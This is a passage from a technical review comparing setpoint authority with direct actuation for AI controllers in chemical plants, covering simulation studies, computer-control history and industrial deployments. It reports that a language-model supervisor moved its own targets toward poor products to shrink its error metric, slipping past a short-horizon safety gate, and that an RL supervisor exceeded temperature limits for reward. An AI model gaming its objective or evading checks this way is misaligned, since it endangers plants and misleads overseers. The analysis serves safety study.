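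However, the AI supervisor broke the compressors' temperature limits more often, and by more in total, than either the nonlinear MPC or the fixed setpoints, so the plant was less safe with it on this measure. The supervisor had 80 to 90% more violations than the nonlinear MPC.

The supervisor's changes were bounded and the protective loops kept working, but the arrangement did not enforce the compressor's temperature limits. These limits appeared only as penalties in the reward, so the supervisor could exceed them in exchange for better pressure control. Neto and colleagues recommend adding hard limits or a shield.

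The reported training episodes lasted 300 seconds, but the test disturbance arrived at 400 seconds. Unless training used different timing, the supervisor was never trained on this disturbance, and one of its inputs, the time, was outside its training range. The comparison with MPC is also weaker than it sounds, because this MPC chose among only 16 randomly generated plans at a time.

### Language models that adjust valves or gains

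A language model can act without training on the plant, but it responds slowly and may give different answers to the same question. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) finds that researchers consistently place the model above a low-level controller. The survey treats the model's computation time as a delay in the control loop, since each answer relies on measurements taken before the computation began. With the drum's outlet shut, its level could rise by 1.1 m during a one-minute computation.

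In *An experiment of using a large language model to control a water tank system* (2026), Wen, Roberts and colleagues tested a language model in two roles. According to the summary by Shou and colleagues, the model failed to regulate the process when it controlled the actuator directly. When it instead adjusted the gains of a PID controller, the response improved under normal conditions, but the model's adjustments became irregular when a measurement kept drifting.

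The failure under drift is plausible because no choice of gains can correct a sensor error. If the drum's level sensor drifted slowly, a PI loop would hold the wrong level, and retuning the loop would only add a second disturbance. However, the experiment does not test setpoint authority, because the supervising model changed only the gains.

Language models have directly controlled some physical equipment. *Large Language Models for Control* (2025) describes a greenhouse testbed with a live plant, where the controller regulates temperature by coordinating a fan and a heater. A greenhouse tolerates control errors much better than a vessel that can overflow in two or three minutes.

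Shou and colleagues used language models only to tune PID loops and checked every proposed set of gains in simulation. Their 200 test processes were simple linear models with a time delay. A set of gains passed if the response settled, overshot by less than 15% and ended within 1% of the setpoint.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general-purpose language model, passed on its first attempt in 56.5% of cases, and Qwen3.7-Plus in 71%. Qwen3-0.6B, a far smaller model, passed in 15.5% before special training and 94% afterwards. Its training examples came from an established tuning formula, so an engineer who already has a model of the process could use the formula instead. The tests had no measurement noise or valve limits, and Shou and colleagues say their benchmark does not show that the method is ready for a plant.

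### A language model that sets distillation targets

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, a July 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Christian Rosenthal, tests setpoint authority in much more detail. The plant is Column A, a standard simulated distillation column with 40 stages. The top product should be 99% lighter component and the bottom product 1%. Correcting one product disturbs the other.

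Every five minutes DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposed a target for each product. Rosenthal tested it above a linear MPC, with and without a *gate* that checked its proposals. He compared these arrangements with the MPC alone and with PID loops alone, both at fixed targets. The gate is an ordinary program that works as follows:

1. It copies the current state of the simulated column.
2. It simulates the next 30 minutes with the proposed targets, assuming that the feed does not change.
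3. It checks the result against nine limits, which cover purity, liquid levels, physically possible flows and compositions, and the range of the actuators.
4. If the result is within every limit, it passes on the targets. Otherwise it keeps the last targets it accepted and records which limit failed and by how much.

The gate resembles a reference governor but provides a weaker guarantee, because it checks only the next 30 minutes and leaves no margin for disturbances. Its fallback targets may therefore become unsafe later.

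The gate also had a perfect model, because it simulated the column with the same program that served as the plant. On a real column, someone would have to estimate the 82 variables that describe the column's state, many of which have no sensor.

The language model helped most when the column started away from its targets. Rosenthal added up the size of the error over each run, and the 95th percentile of this total was 58.6 for the language model and 162.1 for the MPC. However, about 416 of the language model's 800 runs in this test failed, so the comparison may favour it by leaving out difficult cases. The MPC also used one set of weights for all 16 operating points, and Rosenthal did not test a nonlinear MPC or one whose settings changed with the operating point.

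When the column started on target and the feed changed, the language model's error was about ten times the MPC's (3.90 against 0.38). The next table gives the errors at the column's normal operating point, without the gate. Values for the language model are medians of ten runs.

| Change in the feed | PID alone | Language model above PID | MPC alone | Language model above MPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
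| Flow up 20% | 0.331 | 1.020 | 0.013 | 0.133 |
| Flow down 20% | 0.304 | 0.549 | 0.021 | 0.198 |
| Light component up 10% | 0.018 | 0.139 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Light component down 10% | 0.018 | 0.147 | 0.006 | 0.013 |

Adding the language model to the PID loops made every result worse, and adding it to the MPC made three of the four worse. The targets had not changed, so a supervisor could have done well by leaving the setpoints alone.

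### Why the language model moved its own targets

The worst errors came from what Rosenthal calls *passive following*, in which the language model changed the targets to match poor products instead of holding the specification. This happened in six of ten runs at one operating point, after a 20% rise in feed flow pushed the products off specification. Its prompt included an instruction to minimise the error but did not make clear that the specification was fixed, so moving the target could look like a way to reduce the error.

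The gate reduced the 95th-percentile error from 11.46 to 0.77, but it could not prevent the problem from starting. Each early change looked safe for the next 30 minutes, so the gate accepted it. By the time the gate blocked a proposal, the last accepted targets were already off specification, and none of the runs Rosenthal checked recovered within the hour. A gate of this kind would likewise accept a daily rise of 1 cm in the drum's setpoint.

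Adding one clarifying instruction to the prompt worked better than the gate. Passive following fell from six runs in ten to none, and the median error fell from 6.40 to 0.13, compared with 0.49 for the gate with the old prompt. But a prompt can't guarantee this behavior, and Rosenthal tested the new wording only on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at three operating points.

The gate caused a different problem by blocking 590 of 1,839 proposals in the main gate test. Of those blocks, 534 involved the upper purity limit of 99%. The purity target was also 99%, so any overshoot by the MPC exceeded the limit.

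Of the 590 blocks, 318 replaced a poor proposal with the correct specification, and 221 replaced the specification with itself. The other 51 ended the run because the gate had not accepted any earlier target to fall back on. At one operating point where the language model usually behaved well, all 50 runs ended at the first decision. Rosenthal's first recommendation is to leave a small margin between the target and the limit.

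A second language model, Nemotron-3-Super, also handled disturbances worse than the MPC, with 1.7 to 2 times the error. It finished only 33 of its 800 runs from off-target starts, too few to confirm DeepSeek's advantage there.

Other researchers have proposed different checks on a language model's actions. *Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models*, by Vyas and Mercangöz, combines an operator agent with a validator and a "reprompter". Nogueira and Skogestad (2026) give each control loop its own language-model agent and use a fixed program to settle conflicts between constraints. According to Rosenthal, they demonstrated this on a single ventilation system.

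### Hierarchy or knowledge of the limits?

The air separation result could mean that the plant is safer with a controller beneath the AI, or with something beneath the AI that enforces the limits. The drum shows how much the two explanations differ. Suppose the level is 1.5 m, the inflow is 2.0 m³/min, and the AI gives the most dangerous command it can.

| | Nothing beneath the AI enforces the 3.0 m limit | Something beneath the AI enforces it |
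|---|---|---|
| Setpoint authority | AI requests 3.5 m; the SIS trips after 99 seconds | A reference governor keeps the level below 3.0 m |
| Direct actuation | AI shuts the outlet; the SIS trips after 90 seconds | A filter raises the outflow before the level reaches 3.0 m |

The level loop alone delays the trip by only nine seconds because it follows a dangerous setpoint. The limit prevents the trip in both arrangements.

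In the air separation study, the MPC accounted for the temperature limit and kept the plant within it. In the gas-compression study, the PI loops did not account for the temperature limits, and the plant exceeded them more often under the AI than with fixed setpoints. Setpoint authority alone therefore did not protect the equipment. The two studies used different plants and algorithms, so they are only indirect evidence that accounting for the limits made the difference.

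The hierarchy still has advantages, because the AI has fewer outputs to learn and the lower loops correct disturbances between its decisions. Its performance also depends on the quality of those loops. In the distillation study, errors were 3 to 37 times larger when the language model sent setpoints to PID loops than when the same model sent them to the MPC.

A better experiment would test all four combinations in the drum table on one plant, with the same number of AI outputs in each. For the air separation study, this would mean adding one version in which the direct agent has a filter and another in which the MPC has no limits. If the filtered direct agent stayed within the limits as well as the agent above the MPC, an owner would have less reason to prefer setpoint authority on that plant. With direct actuation, the owner would still have to provide a fallback controller and replace the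 other functions of the missing loops.

### What the simulators leave out

A learned controller can exploit any regularity in its simulator, including ones that the real plant lacks. The air separation agents knew the next 12 hours of electricity prices exactly. Neto and colleagues acknowledge that their compressor model omits sensor noise, worn actuators and ageing equipment. A plant owner would first need to know how much worse each controller performs when the model is wrong.

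Except for the water-tank experiment, the studies also left out the faults that make the choice of authority important. The air separation and gas-compression tests included no stuck valve, failed sensor or lost connection, and the distillation scenarios changed only the feed or left the plant undisturbed. Setpoint authority relies on a working control loop, so these tests did not cover the conditions in which its protection would disappear. The water-tank experiment included a sensor problem, and the language model's supervision became irregular.

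The AI may be less useful than these comparisons suggest, because the baselines were weak. The PI baseline kept the compressor setpoints fixed, whereas an operator would probably adjust them after a large change in flow. On the distillation column, the MPC had to use one set of weights across operating points that needed different ones. In both the gas-compression and distillation studies, giving an AI authority over setpoints sometimes made the plant perform worse than leaving those setpoints alone. These results are harder to dismiss, because stronger baselines would only make the AI look worse.

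## AI controllers in working plants

Published results from AI controllers cover only a few working plants, but engineers faced the same choice between setpoint authority and direct actuation around 1960, when they first connected digital computers to plant processes.

### Computers that set targets

In 1959 Texaco put a digital computer, the RW-300, in control of a polymerisation unit at its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. Bennett (2002), in *Control and the Digital Computer*, calls it the first industrial control system based on a digital computer. The computer read 103 measurements and had 14 outputs. Nine changed the setpoints of analogue controllers, and the other five went directly to the reactor's feed valves. The computer cost about $300,000, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *History of the HPI* (2022), and Texaco hoped to make the unit 6 to 10% more efficient.

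The computer's maker explained why most outputs should be setpoints in *How To Plan Computer Control* (Phister, 1959). Phister noted that conventional controllers could correct rapid disturbances, while the computer might read the process only at intervals of two minutes to an hour. The plant could also go back to conventional control if the computer failed. He wanted extra devices to switch the computer off in abnormal conditions and hold the setpoints at their last values until an operator took over. He expected operators to have to take over only every couple of months, so they would need regular training to stay in practice.

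Computer supervision did not always last. In the Computer History Museum's *We’ve Heard of ROLMs; But What the Heck is a Dual-ROLM?* (2011), a writer remembers being spooked by control knobs that turned by themselves as an IBM 1800 computer changed the setpoints at a mill. The optimising programs worked, but staff often ran the processes by hand anyway, and the computer ended up mostly collecting data.

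### Computers that replaced the controllers

The next step was *direct digital control*, in which one computer did the work of many analogue controllers and moved the valves itself. Monsanto tried it for three months in 1962 at an ethylene unit in Texas. In November of that year, the British company ICI started up a much larger system, with 224 measurements and 98 control loops, at its soda ash plant in Fleetwood, Lancashire. Bennett says it ran for three years, while the Science Museum Group's *Argus 200 process control computer* dates the installation from 1962 to 1969.

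The main attraction was cost. An analogue system needed a controller for every loop, but a computer could add loops cheaply, and engineers could change a loop without rewiring it. Kloch and Schoeffler (1964), in *Direct digital control at the threshold*, report an estimated saving of $500 to $1,000 per loop for a 200-loop plant. In Monsanto's trial, the computer read ten variables on a distillation column once a second and used a sampled version of PI control. All ten loops responded at least as well as they had under analogue controllers.

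These computers had direct actuation, but their program was simple. For each loop, it calculated a valve movement from the present error, the previous error and two constants. If a measurement went outside its limits, the computer sounded an alarm and returned control to the operator. An engineer could check the whole calculation by hand, which nobody can do with a neural network.

A computer failure could stop every loop at once, whereas a failed analogue controller affected only one. Potential users wanted the computer to be available 99.95% of the time, which allows about four hours of downtime a year. Kloch and Schoeffler thought computers would have to become ten times more reliable to achieve this.

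Many early plants kept analogue controllers as backups for their critical loops. According to Bennett, manufacturers modified their electronic controllers to take over if the computer failed to send a new output in time. Mode shedding in modern control blocks uses the same idea.

### Why distributed control became standard

By the mid-1970s, microprocessors let manufacturers divide the work among many small, networked digital controllers. Yokogawa and Honeywell both introduced distributed control systems in 1975, and both claim to have been first. In Yokogawa's *Decades of Success with CENTUM Systems at the Historic Yawata Steel Works*, the leader of its development team recalls that the failure of a direct digital control computer could cause the loss of all control of a process. So his team spread the loops over separate controllers but kept the data in one place for the operators. Honeywell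 gives a similar reason for its system, in which the failure of one module would not necessarily stop the others.

*Three decades of DCS technology* (McMahon, 2005) describes how distributed control then replaced both earlier arrangements, the supervisory computer above analogue controllers and the single computer that ran everything. This took time, and Konishi, in *CENTUM-History*, dates the rapid spread of distributed control in Japan to the late 1980s and early 1990s.

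Computers move the valves in almost every modern plant. Engineers solved the problem of computer failures by limiting how many loops one failure could affect and by adding backup processors. Neither measure would stop a bad command from an AI system whose computer is working properly, and a backup processor running the same neural network would send the same command.

### The butadiene column at ENEOS Materials

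The best-documented case of direct actuation by AI is at a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. JSR owned the plant when the project began in 2020, and the business became ENEOS Materials in April 2022.

Operators had to keep the liquid level in the column steady while using as much waste heat as possible, because steam had to supply the rest. The other substances in the feed boil at nearly the same temperature as butadiene, and rain or snow could suddenly change the column's behaviour. Operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. Staff interviewed in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* say they had tried and failed to automate the valves with the distributed control system and advanced process control.

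According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), ENEOS chose the column because the company wanted a process that still needed frequent attention, had useful data and offered worthwhile savings. It did not want to replace conventional control where that already worked.

The AI uses a reinforcement learning algorithm called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), which Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The project moved from simulation to direct actuation in three stages:

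1. Engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information and operating data, and trained the AI on it. They then checked the AI's decisions against past records, including periods when the plant had problems, and against live data. If they could not explain its behaviour or see an energy benefit, they returned to training.
2. For six months the AI only gave advice. Operators reviewed the valve settings it recommended and typed the ones they accepted into the control system.
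3. The AI then wrote the valve settings itself. It ran the column from 17 January to 21 February 2022, a total of 35 days or 840 hours, without a manual takeover or any product that failed its specification.

The AI connected to the plant's ordinary control system through an OPC interface, and Yokogawa (2022) states that it changed the manipulated variables directly. This counts as direct actuation, even though the AI's commands reached the valves through the control system.

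After a maintenance shutdown, the AI returned to service and ran for most of the following year, while the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C between seasons. In March 2023 the companies announced that ENEOS had formally adopted it. They reported 40% less steam use than under manual control and a similar cut in the associated carbon dioxide emissions. Control Global reports that by 2026 the AI had been in use for more than four years without model-related problems.

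### How ENEOS protects the column

A manager told Control Global that the AI at the ENEOS plant "was never the only safety barrier". ENEOS placed rule-based limits on the AI and left the existing alarms and interlocks active. Interlocks block or force an action when certain conditions hold. The plant also has separate emergency shutdown equipment, and the companies planned what staff would do if the AI malfunctioned.

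The companies have not published the rules that limit the AI, so outsiders cannot tell whether the limits are fixed ranges or, like the drum's minimum outflow, depend on the state of the column. The published safety case for the column consists of testing, limits and interlocks, with no formal proof that the limits are sufficient.

Operators can stop the AI and return to normal operation through the distributed control system. But plant staff had been unable to automate these two valves with that system, so the fallback is probably an operator adjusting them by hand. This would be too slow for the drum but is more reasonable for a column that people used to run that way.

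Recognising when to take over may be the harder part. During the 35-day run, operators phoned a manager several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The AI stayed on, and the column ran well. Operators may have learned that strange valve movements are normal, which could make them slower to react to a real fault. A clear rule would help, such as stopping the AI whenever the level leaves a stated band. Staff say the AI keeps the level within 5% of its target, and they would like to reduce that to 2%.

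It is also unclear how much the AI has changed since the first test. Yokogawa (2023) says the same model remained usable after the plant was modified during a shutdown, but according to the company's interview with the staff, a new version with better stability started in April 2022. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns. Staff were also working on another version and planned to return to the current one if the new one failed. Keeping the old version is a sensible precaution against bad retraining, but it helps only after someone notices the problem.

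### Direct actuation at a supervisor's pace

ENEOS gave the AI control of the valves, but the job it took over had required about four adjustments an hour, a rate typical of supervisory control. The published accounts do not include how often the AI moves the valves.

The drum in the worked example could trip within 15 minutes if its outflow stayed fixed. The Yokkaichi column must therefore respond more slowly than the drum, or other control loops must absorb the fast disturbances. Much of the process around the column was already automated.

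A slow process gives people time to notice and correct a mistake, which is some of the protection that a regulatory loop provides under setpoint authority. A large enough move by the AI removes that protection. If the AI suddenly shuts a valve, the column responds as fast as the physics allows, however rarely the AI normally acts. Limits on the size of each move are therefore as important as the usual interval between moves.

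The result also provides little evidence about faster uses of the same algorithm. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry*, a Yokogawa executive says the company's AI can run control cycles as short as 0.01 seconds. An operator could not review individual commands at that speed, or type them in by hand for a six-month trial. An owner would need an automatic fallback and a different way to test the AI before giving it control.

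### Fadhili: several agents with unclear authority

Aramco has installed several AI agents based on the same algorithm at its Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. They help run the acid gas removal unit, which uses chemicals called amines to remove hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas. The plant then heats the amines with steam to release the absorbed gases, so that the amines can be reused.

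Engineer Live's *AI agency* describes a rollout similar to the one at ENEOS. Yokogawa trained the agents on a detailed simulator, tested how they behaved near the unit's limits, and introduced them to one part of the unit after another. The existing safety and interlock functions stayed in place. Preliminary results show 10 to 15% less amine and steam use and about 5% less electricity use, and operators report fewer manual interventions.

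The article does not say whether the agents write setpoints or valve positions. In its 2022 announcement, Yokogawa distinguishes AI that writes manipulated variables, which it calls "autonomous control", from AI that enters setpoints for existing loops, and it lists FKDPP under autonomous control. The Fadhili agents also use FKDPP and are given the same label, which suggests direct actuation. However, companies use "autonomous" loosely, and a gas plant like this would normally have many working loops whose setpoints an AI could change. The evidence is too weak to count Fadhili as a second case of direct actuation.

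The choice between setpoint authority and direct actuation matters more at Fadhili than on a single column, because several agents act on connected equipment. If the agents set valve positions directly, an error by one disturbs the process and the others have to correct it. Either way, someone has to check the agents' combined actions, as with the electrolyser's pressure and load. The article reports that the agents can handle interacting variables but does not explain how they coordinate.

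Engineer Live also says the algorithm finds its control strategy without a predefined model. This is true only in a narrow sense, because the agents learned from a simulator, which is itself a model of the plant.

### Google's data-centre cooling

The cooling systems in Google's data centres use pumps, valves and heat exchangers, as process plants do. In 2016 Google used an AI system to recommend settings to the operators. By 2018 the AI was changing the settings itself.

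DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described the safeguards in August 2018. Every five minutes, an AI system in the cloud read thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions and chose those it expected to use the least energy within its safety limits. The AI discarded actions whose effects it could not predict with confidence. It also checked its choice against limits written by the operators, and the local control system checked the commands again when they arrived. Operators could turn off AI control at any time, which returned the cooling system to its ordinary automatic rules.

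This fallback was stronger than the one at ENEOS because an automatic controller was ready to take over. The second check also ran at the data centre, so it still worked if the cloud system or the connection failed. DeepMind reported that energy savings grew from an initial 12% to about 30% after several months, although it had confined the AI to a narrow operating range. Later trials with the cooling company Trane Technologies saved 9% and 13% at two commercial buildings.

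A five-minute cycle and cloud hosting suit data-centre cooling because the ordinary control system can handle faster changes. An overheated data centre can lose expensive equipment and interrupt services, but unlike a refinery, it does not contain large quantities of flammable or toxic material. The cooling results are better evidence for the design of the safeguards than for using the same AI on a refinery.

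### AI for abnormal situations

The systems at ENEOS and Google mainly optimise normal operation, while Honeywell's Experion Cognition is meant to help when something starts to go wrong. *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (Hydrocarbon Processing, 2026) reports a live proof of concept at Borouge International's petrochemical site in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. The system makes recommendations and "automated decisions", and its agents act on the operator's behalf to resolve abnormal conditions.

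An automated decision could be a new setpoint, a valve movement or the start of a fixed emergency procedure, and these need very different safeguards. The announcement describes the trial's efficiency gain as potential. Borouge's chief operating officer calls the project the petrochemical industry's first autonomous operation by AI, though the AI at ENEOS had already been running a butadiene column for four years. The two companies may define autonomy differently.

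AI is difficult to introduce in abnormal situations. These situations are rare, so there is little data to learn from, and operators have less time to check a decision. The SIS may also soon have to act.

Honeywell expects the system to let less experienced operators run a plant with knowledge comparable to a veteran's, and to widen each operator's responsibilities. This addresses a shortage of skilled staff, but if the AI stops during an upset, a less experienced operator has to take over a larger part of the plant. Phister's advice to keep operators in training would also be harder to follow, because some might never have run the plant without the computer.

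### Evonik keeps the operator in control

Evonik Oxeno, a German chemical company, uses AI at its sites in Marl and Antwerp without giving it control. Its COMPAS project began with more than a million simulations of operating conditions. These calculations were too slow to use during operation, so engineers trained AI models to reproduce the results within seconds.

One application is a distillation process that separates 1-butene from similar hydrocarbons. Plants like this often use more energy than necessary to keep the product safely within its specification. The AI searches for the conditions that meet the specification with the least energy and shows them on a dashboard. The operator decides whether to use them. Evonik reports that the first applications cut steam use by about 6% and carbon dioxide emissions by over 8.8%.

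Chemical Processing traces the steam figure to a paper that Evonik researchers published in October 2026. The paper associates the dashboard, introduced in late 2024, with an average 6% fall in daily steam consumption. Evonik's own article reports a fall in *specific* steam consumption, which normally means steam per tonne of product. The difference matters if output changed over the same period, since a plant usually needs less steam each day when it makes less product.

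Evonik is also developing a way to transfer the AI's results to the control system automatically. The models could stay the same, but the safety case would have to change. An operator can currently reject a recommendation because a pump is under repair or a sensor looks wrong. With automatic transfer, the control system would have to receive the pump's repair status and check the sensor itself.

### Comparing the reported results

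| System | What the AI may write | Fallback | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS Materials, Yokkaichi | Positions of two valves | Operators stop the AI and use the control system; interlocks remain active | About 40% less steam than under manual control |
| Aramco, Fadhili | Setpoints or valve positions; not specified | Interlocks remain active; controller fallback not described | 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less electricity |
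| Google data-centre cooling | Cooling settings, after a check by the local control system | Ordinary automatic rules | Energy savings of 12%, rising to about 30% |
| Honeywell and Borouge, Ruwais | "Automated decisions"; type unclear | Unclear | Potential efficiency gain |
| Evonik COMPAS, Marl and Antwerp | Nothing; it advises operators | Operators already in control | About 6% less steam |

The table does not establish that direct actuation saves more than advice. Operators had been adjusting two valves on the ENEOS column by hand, so it had more room to improve than a well-automated unit. The 40% figure may also cover only part of the column's steam, since a footnote in Yokogawa's 2023 announcement gives the baseline as the steam "previously used to maintain the liquid level". No site in the table has published a comparison of setpoint authority and direct actuation on the same equipment.

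Nearly all the figures come from plant owners and their suppliers, who have more reason to publicise successes than failed trials. Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's account of the ENEOS project. The company also says it checked the AI against Japanese government guidelines on reliability, but a Yokogawa manager and an ENEOS manager served on the committee that wrote them. Both were probably well qualified to serve, but the check was not an outside assessment.

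Even so, four years of routine use at ENEOS is much stronger evidence than a short demonstration, because a company would be unlikely to keep a controller that regularly spoiled its product. The result shows that an AI can move valves usefully for years on one slow, carefully chosen unit. It is unclear how much of the saving required AI, since an ordinary controller designed with the same simulator and effort might have achieved some of it.

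ENEOS could test the saving by switching the AI off for a week in each season and comparing steam consumption with and without it under similar conditions. Operators would also get practice at running the plant themselves, which they need in case the AI fails. To separate the AI's effect from that of automation in general, the company could run a newly tuned conventional controller during some of those weeks.

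The safety record is harder to assess because none of these projects has published how often its safety system had to act. Four years without a demand on the safety system would show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.75 a year, compared with the 0.1 a year assumed for the drum's level loop. The first 35 days without a demand would rule out only rates above about 31 a year. A more useful record would also include how often the rule-based limits changed or blocked an AI command and how often operators stopped the AI.
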